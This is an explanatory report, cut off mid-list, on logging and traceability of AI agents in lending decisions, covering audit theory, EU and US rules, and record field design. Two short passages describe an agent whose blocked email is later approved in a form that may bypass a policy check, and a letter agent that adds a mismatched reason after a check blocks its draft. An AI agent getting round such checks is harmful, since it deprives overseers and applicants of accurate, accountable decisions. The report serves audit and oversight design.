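# Logging and traceability of AI agents' actions in high-stakes automated decisions

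## What has to be reconstructed, and why accountability depends on it

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and uses the results to choose the next step. Such agents already update records, cancel reservations and start financial transactions, according to *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026). They also help to assess loan applications, review financial-crime alerts and write to customers. When one of these decisions goes wrong, somebody has to work out what information the agent had, what it produced and did, and which people and instructions were involved.

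Logging means storing an entry for each step as the agent takes it. Traceability means being able to follow those entries back from an outcome to whatever produced it. Official definitions of traceability differ slightly. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, quotes two of them. One, from an international software standard, concerns relationships between things, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. The other, from a control by NIST, the US standards agency, concerns tracing a security-relevant action "to the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". Someone investigating an automated decision needs both kinds of link, from step to step and from the steps to a person or firm.

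### How an agent reaches a decision

The language model inside an agent only returns text. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, carries out actions such as opening a credit file or sending an email.

A run is one execution of the agent on one case, and it proceeds in a loop. The harness assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, the case material and a description of the available tools. The model returns a completion, which is its text or structured output for that request. If the completion contains a tool call (a request to run a named function with particular arguments), the harness runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The loop ends when a completion contains an answer and no tool call, or when the harness stops it.

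The model requests actions and the harness performs them, so an investigator has to check the tool's result, not just the completion, to learn what happened. The model also retains nothing from earlier requests except what the harness includes in the next prompt, and the harness may shorten long documents or drop older messages to save space. The agent's input is therefore the assembled prompt, which can differ from what was in the firm's database at the time.

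Take an invented case. A lender uses one agent to assess loan applications and a second agent to write to applicants. The lender's policy sets a limit on the share of monthly income that may go on debt payments. One application goes like this:

| Step | Who or what acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First agent | Reads the application: income of 3,200 a month |
| 2 | First agent | Fetches the credit file: debt payments of 1,440 a month |
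| 3 | First agent | Computes the ratio: 1,440 / 3,200 = 45% |
| 4 | First agent | Looks up the policy limit: 43% |
| 5 | First agent | Drafts a refusal |
| 6 | A member of staff | Approves the refusal |
| 7 | Second agent | Writes the letter to the applicant |

However, the credit file counted one payment of 240 twice. The applicant's real debt payments are 1,200 a month, which makes the ratio 37.5%, well under the limit. The agent divided correctly, found the right limit and applied it, but the applicant still received a refusal that the lender's policy did not call for.

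### What a row in a database leaves out

The lender's main database may well hold a single row for this application, with a reference number, a date and the word "declined". That row fits the story above, but it would also fit if the agent had misread the income or looked up last year's limit, or if the file was accurate and the applicant was over the limit. Each error calls for a different remedy, and a correct refusal calls for none. A reason code such as "debt too high relative to income" is of limited help, because the same code covers both correct and mistaken refusals.

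Going back to the source does not solve the problem either. Suppose the credit bureau removes the duplicate a week later. An investigator who fetches the file again gets 1,200, computes 37.5% and cannot see why the loan was refused. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, explains that unless a system records where its information came from as it runs, an audit can inspect only the current value, not the history of a past action. Running the agent again may not reproduce the decision, because language models generate text with an element of randomness. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) counts this randomness among the obstacles to traceability and auditing. Asking the model why it refused the loan produces a new completion from a new prompt, which is weak evidence about the earlier run.

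In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards a product that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was live in that channel, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who had approved the deployment. They write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads, but they do not count the firms where this is the case.

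Investigators also ask different questions about the same run. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* distinguishes requests for the policy basis of an action from requests for the origin of its parameters. In the loan case, one investigator might ask why the limit is 43% and another might ask where the 1,440 came from, but only the second question exposes the error.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

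*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the aim, and a firm achieves it when an auditor can tell whether the agent followed policy and, if it did not, who was responsible. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the agent's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A lender can commission an audit of an agent that is not auditable, but the auditors will not have enough trustworthy evidence to reach an answer.

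They write an audit finding as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the verdict on whether the action complied with or violated a rule, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record so that it can be trusted as evidence.

A log may record an action without enough detail to reconstruct what happened. For example, it may show that an agent called a database but omit both the query and the data that came back. Nian and colleagues describe such an action as covered but not recoverable. In the loan case, an entry reading "credit file fetched, success" would be true but useless, because it omits the returned data, which contains the duplicate payment.

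Context includes the retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers around an action. Their example is an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a modified version on the second attempt. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to bypass the check. They acknowledge that a harder version of this problem remains open. A missing entry can mean either that the step never happened or that nobody recorded it, and the log looks the same in both cases.

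An auditor who checks whether the agent broke a rule may find that it did, that it didn't, or that the record doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the lender requires a person to approve every refusal before a letter goes out. To check this, the auditor needs the times of the approval and the letter. If the lender's log has no field for approval times, the auditor cannot tell from it whether the lender followed the rule for any application, however many other events it records. Nian and colleagues state this as a small formal proposition, which they concede is not deep. It covers only rules that a machine could check, so it excludes "treat applicants fairly". Even when the log shows that the agent complied, its decision may be wrong. In the loan case, the agent obeyed the 43% rule on the figures it had, so an audit that checked only compliance would pass a wrong decision.

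Responsibility tends to run along a chain from a user through an agent to a tool and an outside service, often with a human approval on the way. An auditor who has only the second agent's records can see the letter but not the grounds for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging every handover between agents, including the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome. That entry would link the letter to the refusal. To trace the refusal to the duplicate payment, the auditor has to follow the chain outside the lender, to whoever supplied the credit file.

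The other four answers depend on the last item in the list, the trustworthiness of the evidence. The lender keeps the log and may also have the most to lose from it. If an employee can edit an entry without leaving a trace, anyone relying on the log has to take the lender's word for the other four answers.

This list of five rests on an argument about what a finding has to contain, and Nian and colleagues say they have no formal proof that it is complete. Their evidence comes from open-source projects and controlled experiments, with tools they built themselves. They have not carried out a full audit of a single deployed system. They propose ways to measure each item but don't say how much is enough. The list works well as a checklist in the loan case, where every item adds information that the word "declined" leaves out.

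### Reviewable decisions

The idea of judging an automated decision by the records of how it was made predates today's AI agents. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) took it from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Those courts mostly examine whether the official reached a decision properly, rather than whether the decision was right. They check whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, whether the facts were accurate, and whether the person with the power to decide did so or handed the whole matter to someone else. Judges have reviewed decisions this way for decades without direct access to officials' thoughts.

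Cobbe and colleagues call an automated process reviewable if its records let an outsider examine every stage, from commissioning the system, through building the model and making decisions, to any later investigation. They borrow the practice of looking at the whole process from public law, but they do not argue that private firms should meet public-law standards.

This approach suits language models, whose inner workings are hard to interpret. A reviewer can find the double-counted 240 from the data that went into the decision, without a theory of how the model works. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, makes a similar point about bureaucracies, where nobody can demand a neuron-by-neuron account of a clerk's opinion, and such an account would be too complex to mean anything. The approach works better for some errors than for others. If the model had marked the applicant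 down for a turn of phrase in the application, the inputs and outputs of that single run might look unremarkable, and a reviewer would have to compare many runs to notice the error.

Kroll's later *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends traceability beyond the history of a run to how people built the system and for what purpose. For the lender, that includes who chose 43% and why, and who decided not to check incoming credit files for duplicates. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between records *from* a system and records *about* it. The first kind includes the agent's tool calls, and the second includes the risk assessment that someone wrote before switching the agent on.

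Cobbe and colleagues insist that the records of a decision capture what actually happens, because daily practice drifts from the written procedure. The lender's manual may require staff to check each refusal against the file, while staff approve forty refusals in ten minutes. They also insist that a firm should not record everything, because indiscriminate logging takes up storage, endangers the privacy of the people in the records and can overwhelm a reviewer. Records should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to whoever may demand an account.

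That is sensible but difficult to apply in advance. A firm might leave out a full copy of the credit file as disproportionate because it is bulky and sensitive, but in the loan case only that copy reveals the mistake.

### Who can demand an answer

Evidence supports accountability only when somebody uses it. Much of this literature relies on the definition that the political scientist Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a supervisor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. Transparency alone does not qualify, since publishing information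 does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it.

Kroll makes the same point about software, writing that "records alone do not provide accountability" and that they do little for it if people ignore them, never see them or fail to act on them. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about how firms use their records. In 87% of cases the organisation automatically recorded information about its algorithmic systems, and the most common purpose, at 74%, was to monitor or improve performance. Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing data in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and reported on their own workplaces, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that firms keep many records, mostly for their own use.

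Whether accountability requires a record depends on the definition of accountability. Nian and colleagues say that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, because they take accountability to be what an auditor can establish from the evidence. On Bovens's definition the claim is too strong, because a court could summon the lender, hear that no log exists and still impose a penalty. But the court could not base its judgement on what happened to this applicant. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) call liability without accountability "punishment without proof". Kroll gives a real example of such liability, the Ariane 5 rocket, which a software fault destroyed in 1996. The European Space Agency was plainly liable for the loss, but responsibility was spread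 so widely among programmers, designers, testers and managers that no person or team answered for it directly.

Kroll argues that records can be kept about machines but that machines cannot be held accountable, because the accountable party must be a moral agent, a category that includes companies. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, reports that regulators place responsibility on the firm that deploys the agent, while practitioners say such firms struggle to maintain human oversight of every agent and decision. Chaturvedi and colleagues find that the literature refers to human oversight without specifying who reviews decisions, what evidence they use or what authority they have to overrule them.

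If the approval screen showed only "ratio 45%, limit 43%, refuse", the member of staff who approved the refusal had no way to catch the duplicate. Kroll warns that organisations readily blame "human error" by people who had little control over the system. A record of what the screen displayed would protect the approver from such blame and inform the auditor.

The applicant has the best reason to question the decision but the least access to answers. The law gives applicants and supervisors some power to demand answers, though how much depends on the country and the type of decision. In this case, the applicant knows that there is a single payment of 240 and the lender has the total of 1,440, so neither can find the mistake without the other's information.

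## Working out which records the law and supervisors require

Few binding rules mention an AI agent's logs, and the ones that do are short. Supervisors and international bodies give more detailed advice, but usually add that it creates no new obligations. A lender deciding what to record has to distinguish the rules from the advice, because a regulator can penalise it for breaking a law, whereas guidance, oversight reports and consultation papers only show what an examiner may ask about.

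### The duty to log in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logging in systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that put a system in that class, including assessing whether an individual is creditworthy, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The agent that assesses applications in the invented loan case would therefore count as high-risk. The agent that writes the letters is harder to classify, and its status probably depends on whether the provider describes the two agents as one system.

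The logging duty itself is in Article 12, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces with its amended dates. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification"
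- helping the provider to monitor the system after its release
- helping the firm that uses the system to monitor its operation

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing the language model inside a credit agent might qualify. Such a change would be hard to spot in a log that omits the model's version, so the first purpose gives providers a reason to record versions even though Article 12 doesn't mention them.

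All three purposes concern supervising the system as a whole, not explaining why one applicant was refused. But Article 12 also calls for a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and a credit agent's purpose is to assess individual applications. A cautious lender could read that phrase as a reason to log enough to retrace each decision. A lender that wanted to log less could cite the three purposes and keep little more than error counts and alerts.

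The record-keeping duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for Annex III systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to December 2, 2027. High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I) has until August 2, 2028. A European lender that uses a credit agent today may have to keep records under banking or data protection law, but not under Article 12.

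### What Article 12 leaves open for an agent

The Act does not define "event", so a provider could log one event for each loan application or one for every completion and tool call. Article 12 also does not specify whether an entry must include the content of a step or only record that it happened, so an entry such as "credit file fetched, success" might be enough.

Article 12 also omits several things that matter for an agent. It does not mention prompts, blocked or repeated attempts, or handovers between agents. It sets no log format, so two suppliers' logs may be incompatible, and it does not require anyone to protect the log against later changes.

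The legislature was more specific about one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Article 12 gives a minimum list of what these systems must record. Each item has an obvious counterpart in the loan case:

| Minimum record for remote biometric identification | Counterpart in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Start and end date and time of each use | When the run on this application began and ended |
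| The reference database that the system checked | Which credit bureau's file the agent fetched |
| The input data that led to a match | The income of 3,200 and the credit data, with the 240 counted twice |
| The people who verified the result | The member of staff who approved the refusal |

If a list like this had applied to credit, the lender would have kept the evidence of its mistake. But the list is mandatory only for biometric systems, so a credit provider would be following it voluntarily.

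### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 12 concerns how the provider builds the system, while Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs that high-risk systems generate automatically. Under the Act, a provider develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. Both duties cover only logs under the firm's control. The firm must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The main example is data protection law, which can require earlier deletion.

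A lender that builds its own agent on a third-party language model is both provider and deployer, so both articles apply to it. A lender that rents a finished credit agent is only the deployer. If the software company keeps the logs on its own servers, the lender may control very little of the record. It could comply with Article 26(6) and still have nothing to show an auditor. Article 13 helps somewhat by requiring the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. A lender would still be wise to secure a right to copies of the logs in its contract.

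The six-month minimum is short for consumer credit. Suppose the applicant is refused in January and learns of the duplicated payment only in September, when a second lender refuses them for the same reason. If the first lender keeps logs only for the minimum period, it could already have deleted its log of the January decision.

A special rule for financial institutions may prevent the detailed log from being deleted while the bank still holds the application and the refusal. Where EU financial services law already regulates a firm's internal governance, the firm keeps the logs as part of the documentation that this law requires. For a bank, the retention period then depends largely on banking rules, and the logs are among the records that its financial supervisor already inspects. A software company does not become a financial institution by supplying the bank's agent, so this rule does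 not cover it. If six months counts as appropriate to the system's purpose, the supplier could delete the detailed log after that time, even if the bank still holds the other records.

### The missing standards

The Act relies on technical standards to turn its short articles into instructions engineers can follow. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards on several subjects, including logging. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed under Article 40 to meet the requirements it covers.

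These standards are late. According to recital 2 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which sets out the legislature's reasons for the 2026 amendments, delayed standards and the slow creation of national authorities led to a heavier compliance burden than expected.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a standard for logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. In 2025 it reached the stage at which national members vote on a draft. Once published, it would create the EU presumption of conformity only if it were also adopted in Europe and cited in the Official Journal, so a lender whose supplier advertises compliance with ISO/IEC 24970 should check for both. Even then the standard would be voluntary, because a provider can meet Article 12 in another way if it can show that it has done so.

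### American bank guidance and its exclusion of agents

In the United States, the three federal banking regulators decided to leave agents out of their main guidance on models, which they issued on April 17, 2026. It replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had used since 2011. The regulators are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

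The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes guidance on how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern their models, including models they buy. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that support anti-money-laundering work.

In the loan case, the guidance would not apply to the steps that involve no language model either. The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, and they exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules. Dividing 1,440 by 3,200 is simple arithmetic, and comparing the result with 43% is a fixed rule. If the lender also used a statistical credit score, the guidance would cover the model that produced the score but not the agent that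 fetched the score and acted on it.

The exclusion of agents removes a shared starting point for banks but no binding rule, because the guidance is not binding even on the models it covers. The OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The regulators also expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to a footnote in the guidance, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for tools outside the scope.

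The regulators said in April that they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Regulators use such requests to collect comments, and the requests impose no requirements. *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), an August 6 blog post by the software vendor CIMCON, noted that the request still had no published timeline. No published request had been found by early December.

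PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report of June 12 that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations. The Financial Express's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the regulators wanted to understand how banks use the technology and were not yet being prescriptive. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have gone a little further. Their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

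The OCC then issued its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on November 4. The title comes from the government's new name for artificial intelligence, so the framework applies to ordinary AI systems as well as very advanced ones. The uses that examiners may review include credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. One of the framework's sixteen components, "Documentation & Auditability", is in a group called assurance, which is meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls keep working.

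Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes what a bank might document under the framework. Before deployment, the bank may record an agent's purpose, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it can access and what actions it can take. The bank may also treat prompts, outputs and logs as data to govern in their own right. The framework creates no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not even expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks still have an obvious reason to prepare for the questions their examiners may ask.

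### What still binds an American lender

Banks that use agents must follow the same laws as banks that don't. According to Newsroom America, the OCC expects banks to conduct all their activities safely, soundly and in line with the law, whatever technology they use. A lender that refuses an application must still give the applicant specific reasons, and a bank that uses an agent to review financial-crime alerts must still keep the records that anti-money-laundering law requires.

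For the loan case, the most useful American rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and predates AI agents by decades. It requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and any other written or recorded information it used to evaluate the application, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision. The credit file with the duplicated 240 fits that description well, so an American lender that kept only the word "declined" could already be breaking the law.

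How far Regulation B extends into an agent's run is less clear. The completion in which the agent compares 45% with 43% is recorded, but it is arguably a product of the evaluation rather than information used in it. The model's version and the harness's settings are even further from what the drafters had in mind. A lender that kept only what the regulation plainly covers could find the duplicate, but if the agent had instead misread a correct file, the lender might not be able to show how.

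### Prompt logs, model versions and agent inventories

FINRA (2025), the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, is more specific. In its annual oversight report for 2026, it suggests that firms monitor the prompts, responses and outputs of generative AI. This may include storing logs of prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting", and tracking which version of a model the firm used and when. In a separate passage on technology management, FINRA describes firms that collect logs from a broad set of sources and retain them according to legal requirements, business needs and the type of data.

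FINRA suggests logging prompts but does not specify whether, for an agent, this means only what a member of staff typed or the whole prompt that the harness assembled for each request. If the firm saves only what staff typed, such as "assess this application", the log will contain nothing from the credit file. Saving the whole prompt will also record the file's contents, provided that the harness passed them to the model.

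FINRA warns that when agents carry out complicated tasks with many steps, the outcomes can be hard to trace or explain, which complicates auditing. It suggests that firms consider "how to track agent actions and decisions" but leaves the method to them. That may be because, when FINRA published the report in December 2025, brokerage firms most commonly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, and FINRA treated agents as an emerging trend.

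FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements. Its members must still follow its existing rules, including duties to supervise their business and keep records of many customer messages. FINRA regards these rules as technologically neutral, so they still apply when a brokerage firm has an agent do the work. A lender that is not a brokerage firm can use FINRA's suggestions but is not subject to its rules.

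The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) proposes twelve practices for financial institutions of every kind. It recommends "enhanced documentation and logging" for generative and agentic AI where appropriate. For generative AI, its examples are tracking prompt versions, being able to return to an earlier configuration, recording model parameters and logging the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Where a supplier controls these things, the FSB wants the contract to provide for timely information and compensating controls.

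These examples would help an investigator find out what changed between two dates but would do less to explain a single refusal. A prompt version identifies the template written by the lender's staff, which doesn't contain the applicant's data. In the loan case, the chain of thought might read "1,440 divided by 3,200 is 45%, which exceeds 43%". The calculation and comparison are correct, and they would reassure a reviewer who did not have the credit file. The passage that gives these examples doesn't mention the results of tool calls, where the error can be seen.

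The FSB also says that some large banks already keep a central inventory of their AI systems. For agents, they add an identifier, the tools the agent can access, its components and its guardrails. Some of these banks certify an agent for use within defined limits and record those limits in the inventory. Banks with less AI sometimes use a spreadsheet. In Chappidi and colleagues' terms, an inventory entry is a record about a system rather than from it. It could show whether the lender had allowed the agent to draft refusals, but not what the agent read before it drafted this one.

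The FSB's activities are not binding, and it calls the practices a menu that firms can choose from, not an international standard. The June text is also only a consultation, so a final version could change its wording on logging. The FSB asked financial firms and others whether the practices were clear, struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents, and were flexible enough to last. Comments closed on July 22.

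### How specific a logging rule should be

American regulators left agents out because the technology is changing quickly, which is also the main argument against detailed logging rules. A list of required log fields written for the chatbots of a few years ago would probably have omitted tool calls and handovers between agents. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* accepts that rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical but insists that banks remain responsible for the risks. The same publication's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that a bankers' association welcomed the room for innovation, but sees a risk in removing a framework without replacing it.

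A detailed rule could also target the wrong systems. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. A logging rule that applied only to advanced AI would miss the simple agent and burden the drafting model. Cobbe and colleagues' objections to recording everything would also apply to a rule that demanded full logs.

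Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have some tools they can use without new rules. This is persuasive for a bank's general controls, which an examiner can inspect at any time and tell the bank to improve, but weaker for the record of a past decision. If the lender did not save the credit data when the agent fetched it, an examiner cannot restore it by ordering better records later. The harm also falls on the applicant, who had no say in what the lender recorded.

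Leaving the choice to firms also lets the lender decide what evidence will exist against it. Small lenders may not even have that choice, because they buy agents from suppliers who have little reason to offer detailed logs unless the law or a large customer demands them. A common minimum would let every lender ask for the same records. Some agencies have put agents outside their guidance, but *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to do more about AI in finance generally.

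Rapid change in AI is a good reason to avoid rules about the format of records, but a weak reason to avoid rules about their content. The AI Act's biometric list names no type of model. It requires records of when the system ran, what it consulted, which data led to the result and who checked it, and those requirements will still make sense when today's agents are obsolete. Regulation B has lasted for decades because it refers to the information behind a decision, not the technology that processed it. A short rule of this kind, limited to decisions with serious consequences for a person, would have preserved the evidence in the loan case without prescribing how to build an agent.

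A lender could still comply with such a rule on paper by logging every step without recording anything useful. To prevent that, the rule would have to require the data that a tool returned, not just the fact that the agent called it. The rule would also need to be ready before the duty applies. The EU made the mistake of adopting a general duty before the technical detail, which is still to come, and its legislature has since acknowledged the cost to firms that were trying to comply.

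## Choosing what each record contains

In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no supervisory text that prescribes a record format for agents, so a lender has to write its own list of fields before the agent starts work. Nian and colleagues point out that later analysis cannot recover information that is missing from every entry and left no trace elsewhere.

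Their formal model of a run is a useful starting point. It describes each step as

s = (type, in, out, t, ctx)

where *type* is the kind of action, *in* and *out* are its input and output, *t* is the time, and *ctx* is the context, such as whether somebody had approved the step. What belongs under each heading depends on the event:

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Completion | The whole assembled prompt; the model requested and the model that answered; the settings; the full output; why the model stopped |
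| Tool call | The tool and its version; the arguments; the returned result; any error; start and end times; the date the data refers to |
| Approval | The person; the decision; the time; what the person saw; any change or reason the person gave |
| Retry | The earlier attempt; why it failed; what the agent changed |
| Blocked attempt | The action the agent requested; the rule that stopped it; the time |
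| Handover | The sending and receiving agents; the task; the material passed on; the authority to act |
| Memory read or write | The content; the run that wrote it; each run that later read it |
| Configuration change | The new version of the prompt template, policy, tool or harness; who changed it; when it took effect |

Every record also needs its own identifier, the identifier of the run, and the identifier of the event that led to it.

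### Completions

The description of the available tools is the easiest part of the prompt to forget. A reviewer should know whether the lender gave its agent a tool for querying suspicious credit entries before asking why the agent didn't query one.

A lender may request a model by a general name and get an answer from whichever version the supplier is running that day. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of shared field names for monitoring software, has separate fields for the model requested (e.g. "gpt-4") and the model that answered (e.g. "gpt-4-0613"). Ren and colleagues observe that suppliers update hosted models without notice, so the version a firm tested may not be the one it is using.

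The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They may also include a seed, a number that makes a repeat run more likely to produce the same output but does not guarantee it. Recording why the model stopped is also useful, because a completion that reached its length limit may be missing the last of the refusal reasons.

The output often includes the model's own account of its reasoning, which a lender should keep but treat as a claim to check. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's explanation as the weakest of five levels of evidence, below the firm's internal records and well below confirmation from an outside party. In their full example record of an invented share purchase, only the rationale and the stated confidence rely on the agent's own statements.

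Researchers tend to record that weak evidence and omit the rest. Ren and colleagues checked studies of trading agents for five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from each order to the intention behind it, the model's version and configuration, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. Reasoning and inputs were the most common, while human intervention and the link to intention were among the rarest. Their coding is provisional, and it covers only trading research, so it doesn't show what lenders log.

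### Tool calls, and one record written out

The record of a tool call needs both the date the agent made the call and the date the returned data describes. A credit file fetched in mid-January may show balances from the end of December, and a payment made in between would be missing.

Each record also needs a separate field for errors, so that a reviewer can tell a failed lookup from one that found nothing. If the credit bureau's system times out and the harness passes the model an empty list, the agent may treat the applicant as having no debts.

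Here is how the lender could record the call that fetched the credit file in the loan case, with invented details:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record | 20417-04 |
| Run | Assessment of application 20417 |
| Caused by | Record 20417-03, the completion that requested the file |
| Event type | Tool call |
| Agent and version | Loan assessment agent, 3.2 |
| Tool and version | get_credit_file, 1.4 |
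| Arguments | Applicant reference 88213; purpose "loan application" |
| Started and finished | 14 January, 10:42:07 and 10:42:08 UTC |
| Attempt | First |
| Outcome | Success, no error |
| Data as of | 31 December |
| Result: monthly payments | Home improvement loan, account 5520: 610 |
| | Credit card, account 1937: 350 |
| | Car loan, account 4471: 240 |
| | Car loan, account 4471: 240 |
| | Total: 1,440 |
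| Full response | Stored copy F-90112 |
| Passed to the model | Whole result, nothing removed |

The car loan appears twice under one account number, so a reviewer who reads the result can see the mistake. From the amounts alone, the reviewer could only suspect a mistake, because two payments of 240 could belong to two real loans.

Now delete the result and the stored copy, which leaves the call covered but not recoverable, in the terms of Nian and colleagues. Suppose the log still has the agent's completions, though not its prompts, so the reviewer knows that the agent divided 1,440 by 3,200. At least three different histories fit what is left:

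| What the credit file listed | What the agent used | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 610, 350 and one loan of 240 entered twice | 1,440 | An error in the file led to a wrong refusal |
| 610, 350 and two separate loans of 240 | 1,440 | The refusal was correct |
| 610, 350 and one loan of 240 | 1,440 | The agent misread a correct file |

In all three cases the log would show a successful call, a ratio of 45% and a refusal, so even a careful reviewer could not tell the cases apart.

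### Approvals, failed attempts and handovers

Approval records most often leave out what the person saw. The lender can save an image of the screen, or the data shown and the version of the page layout. It should also record when the screen opened and when the person decided. Someone who approves forty refusals in ten minutes averages 15 seconds on each, but without both times the lender couldn't tell a quick check from a case left open during a break.

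Separate records of retries and blocked attempts can explain a mistake in a letter as well as reveal a bypassed check. Suppose the letter-writing agent drafts a refusal that gives no reasons, a check blocks it, and the agent adds a reason that does not match the assessment. A reviewer with access to both drafts and the rule that blocked the first can see how the wrong reason got into the letter.

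When one agent hands over to another, the lender should record both the handover and the material passed on. If the first agent passed on only "refuse, debt too high", the second could not have named the car loan in its letter.

Memory works like a handover from an earlier run to a later one. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a trading agent reads an altered headline on day 1 and stores the belief that a company's outlook is good. That belief leads it to buy shares on days 3 and 5, but not to make an unrelated bond trade on day 4. If the log records each time the agent read the belief, a reviewer can find both purchases and exclude the bond trade. A lender could face the same problem if its agent stored "monthly debts: 1,440" and reused the figure when the applicant reapplied in March.

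Versions belong in their own records because they change less often than cases arrive. Ojewale and colleagues treat prompts, tool descriptions and safety policies as versioned assets, so that a reviewer can trace each change to a person and a time. The lender can then store the text of each version once and put only the version number in each event record. The harness also needs a version number because it controls what is cut from a long prompt, so the model can receive different information in two runs that use the same model and template.

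### How one missing field blocks a whole class of rules

Before it logs anything, a lender can test its list of fields against its own rules, such as "no refusal is sent without prior approval". This works because of a small proposition about missing fields by Nian and colleagues.

Let π be the rule and F the set of fields needed to check it. Here F contains the application number on the approval, the application number on the letter, the approver's decision, the time of the approval and the time of sending. Let S be the steps whose records could supply those fields, here the approvals and the letters. By the proposition, if even one field in F is missing from the records of every step in S, then π(L) = ⊥, where L is the log and ⊥ means that the log supports neither "complied" nor "violated".

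A rule is decidable only if the records of the steps in S together contain every field in F. If a field in F is missing from all of those records, the rule is not decidable. The result follows almost directly from calling the field "required".

Its consequences are less obvious. A log that omits the time of approval leaves several other rules uncheckable too:

- staff must approve or reject a draft within two working days
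- nobody may approve more than thirty refusals an hour
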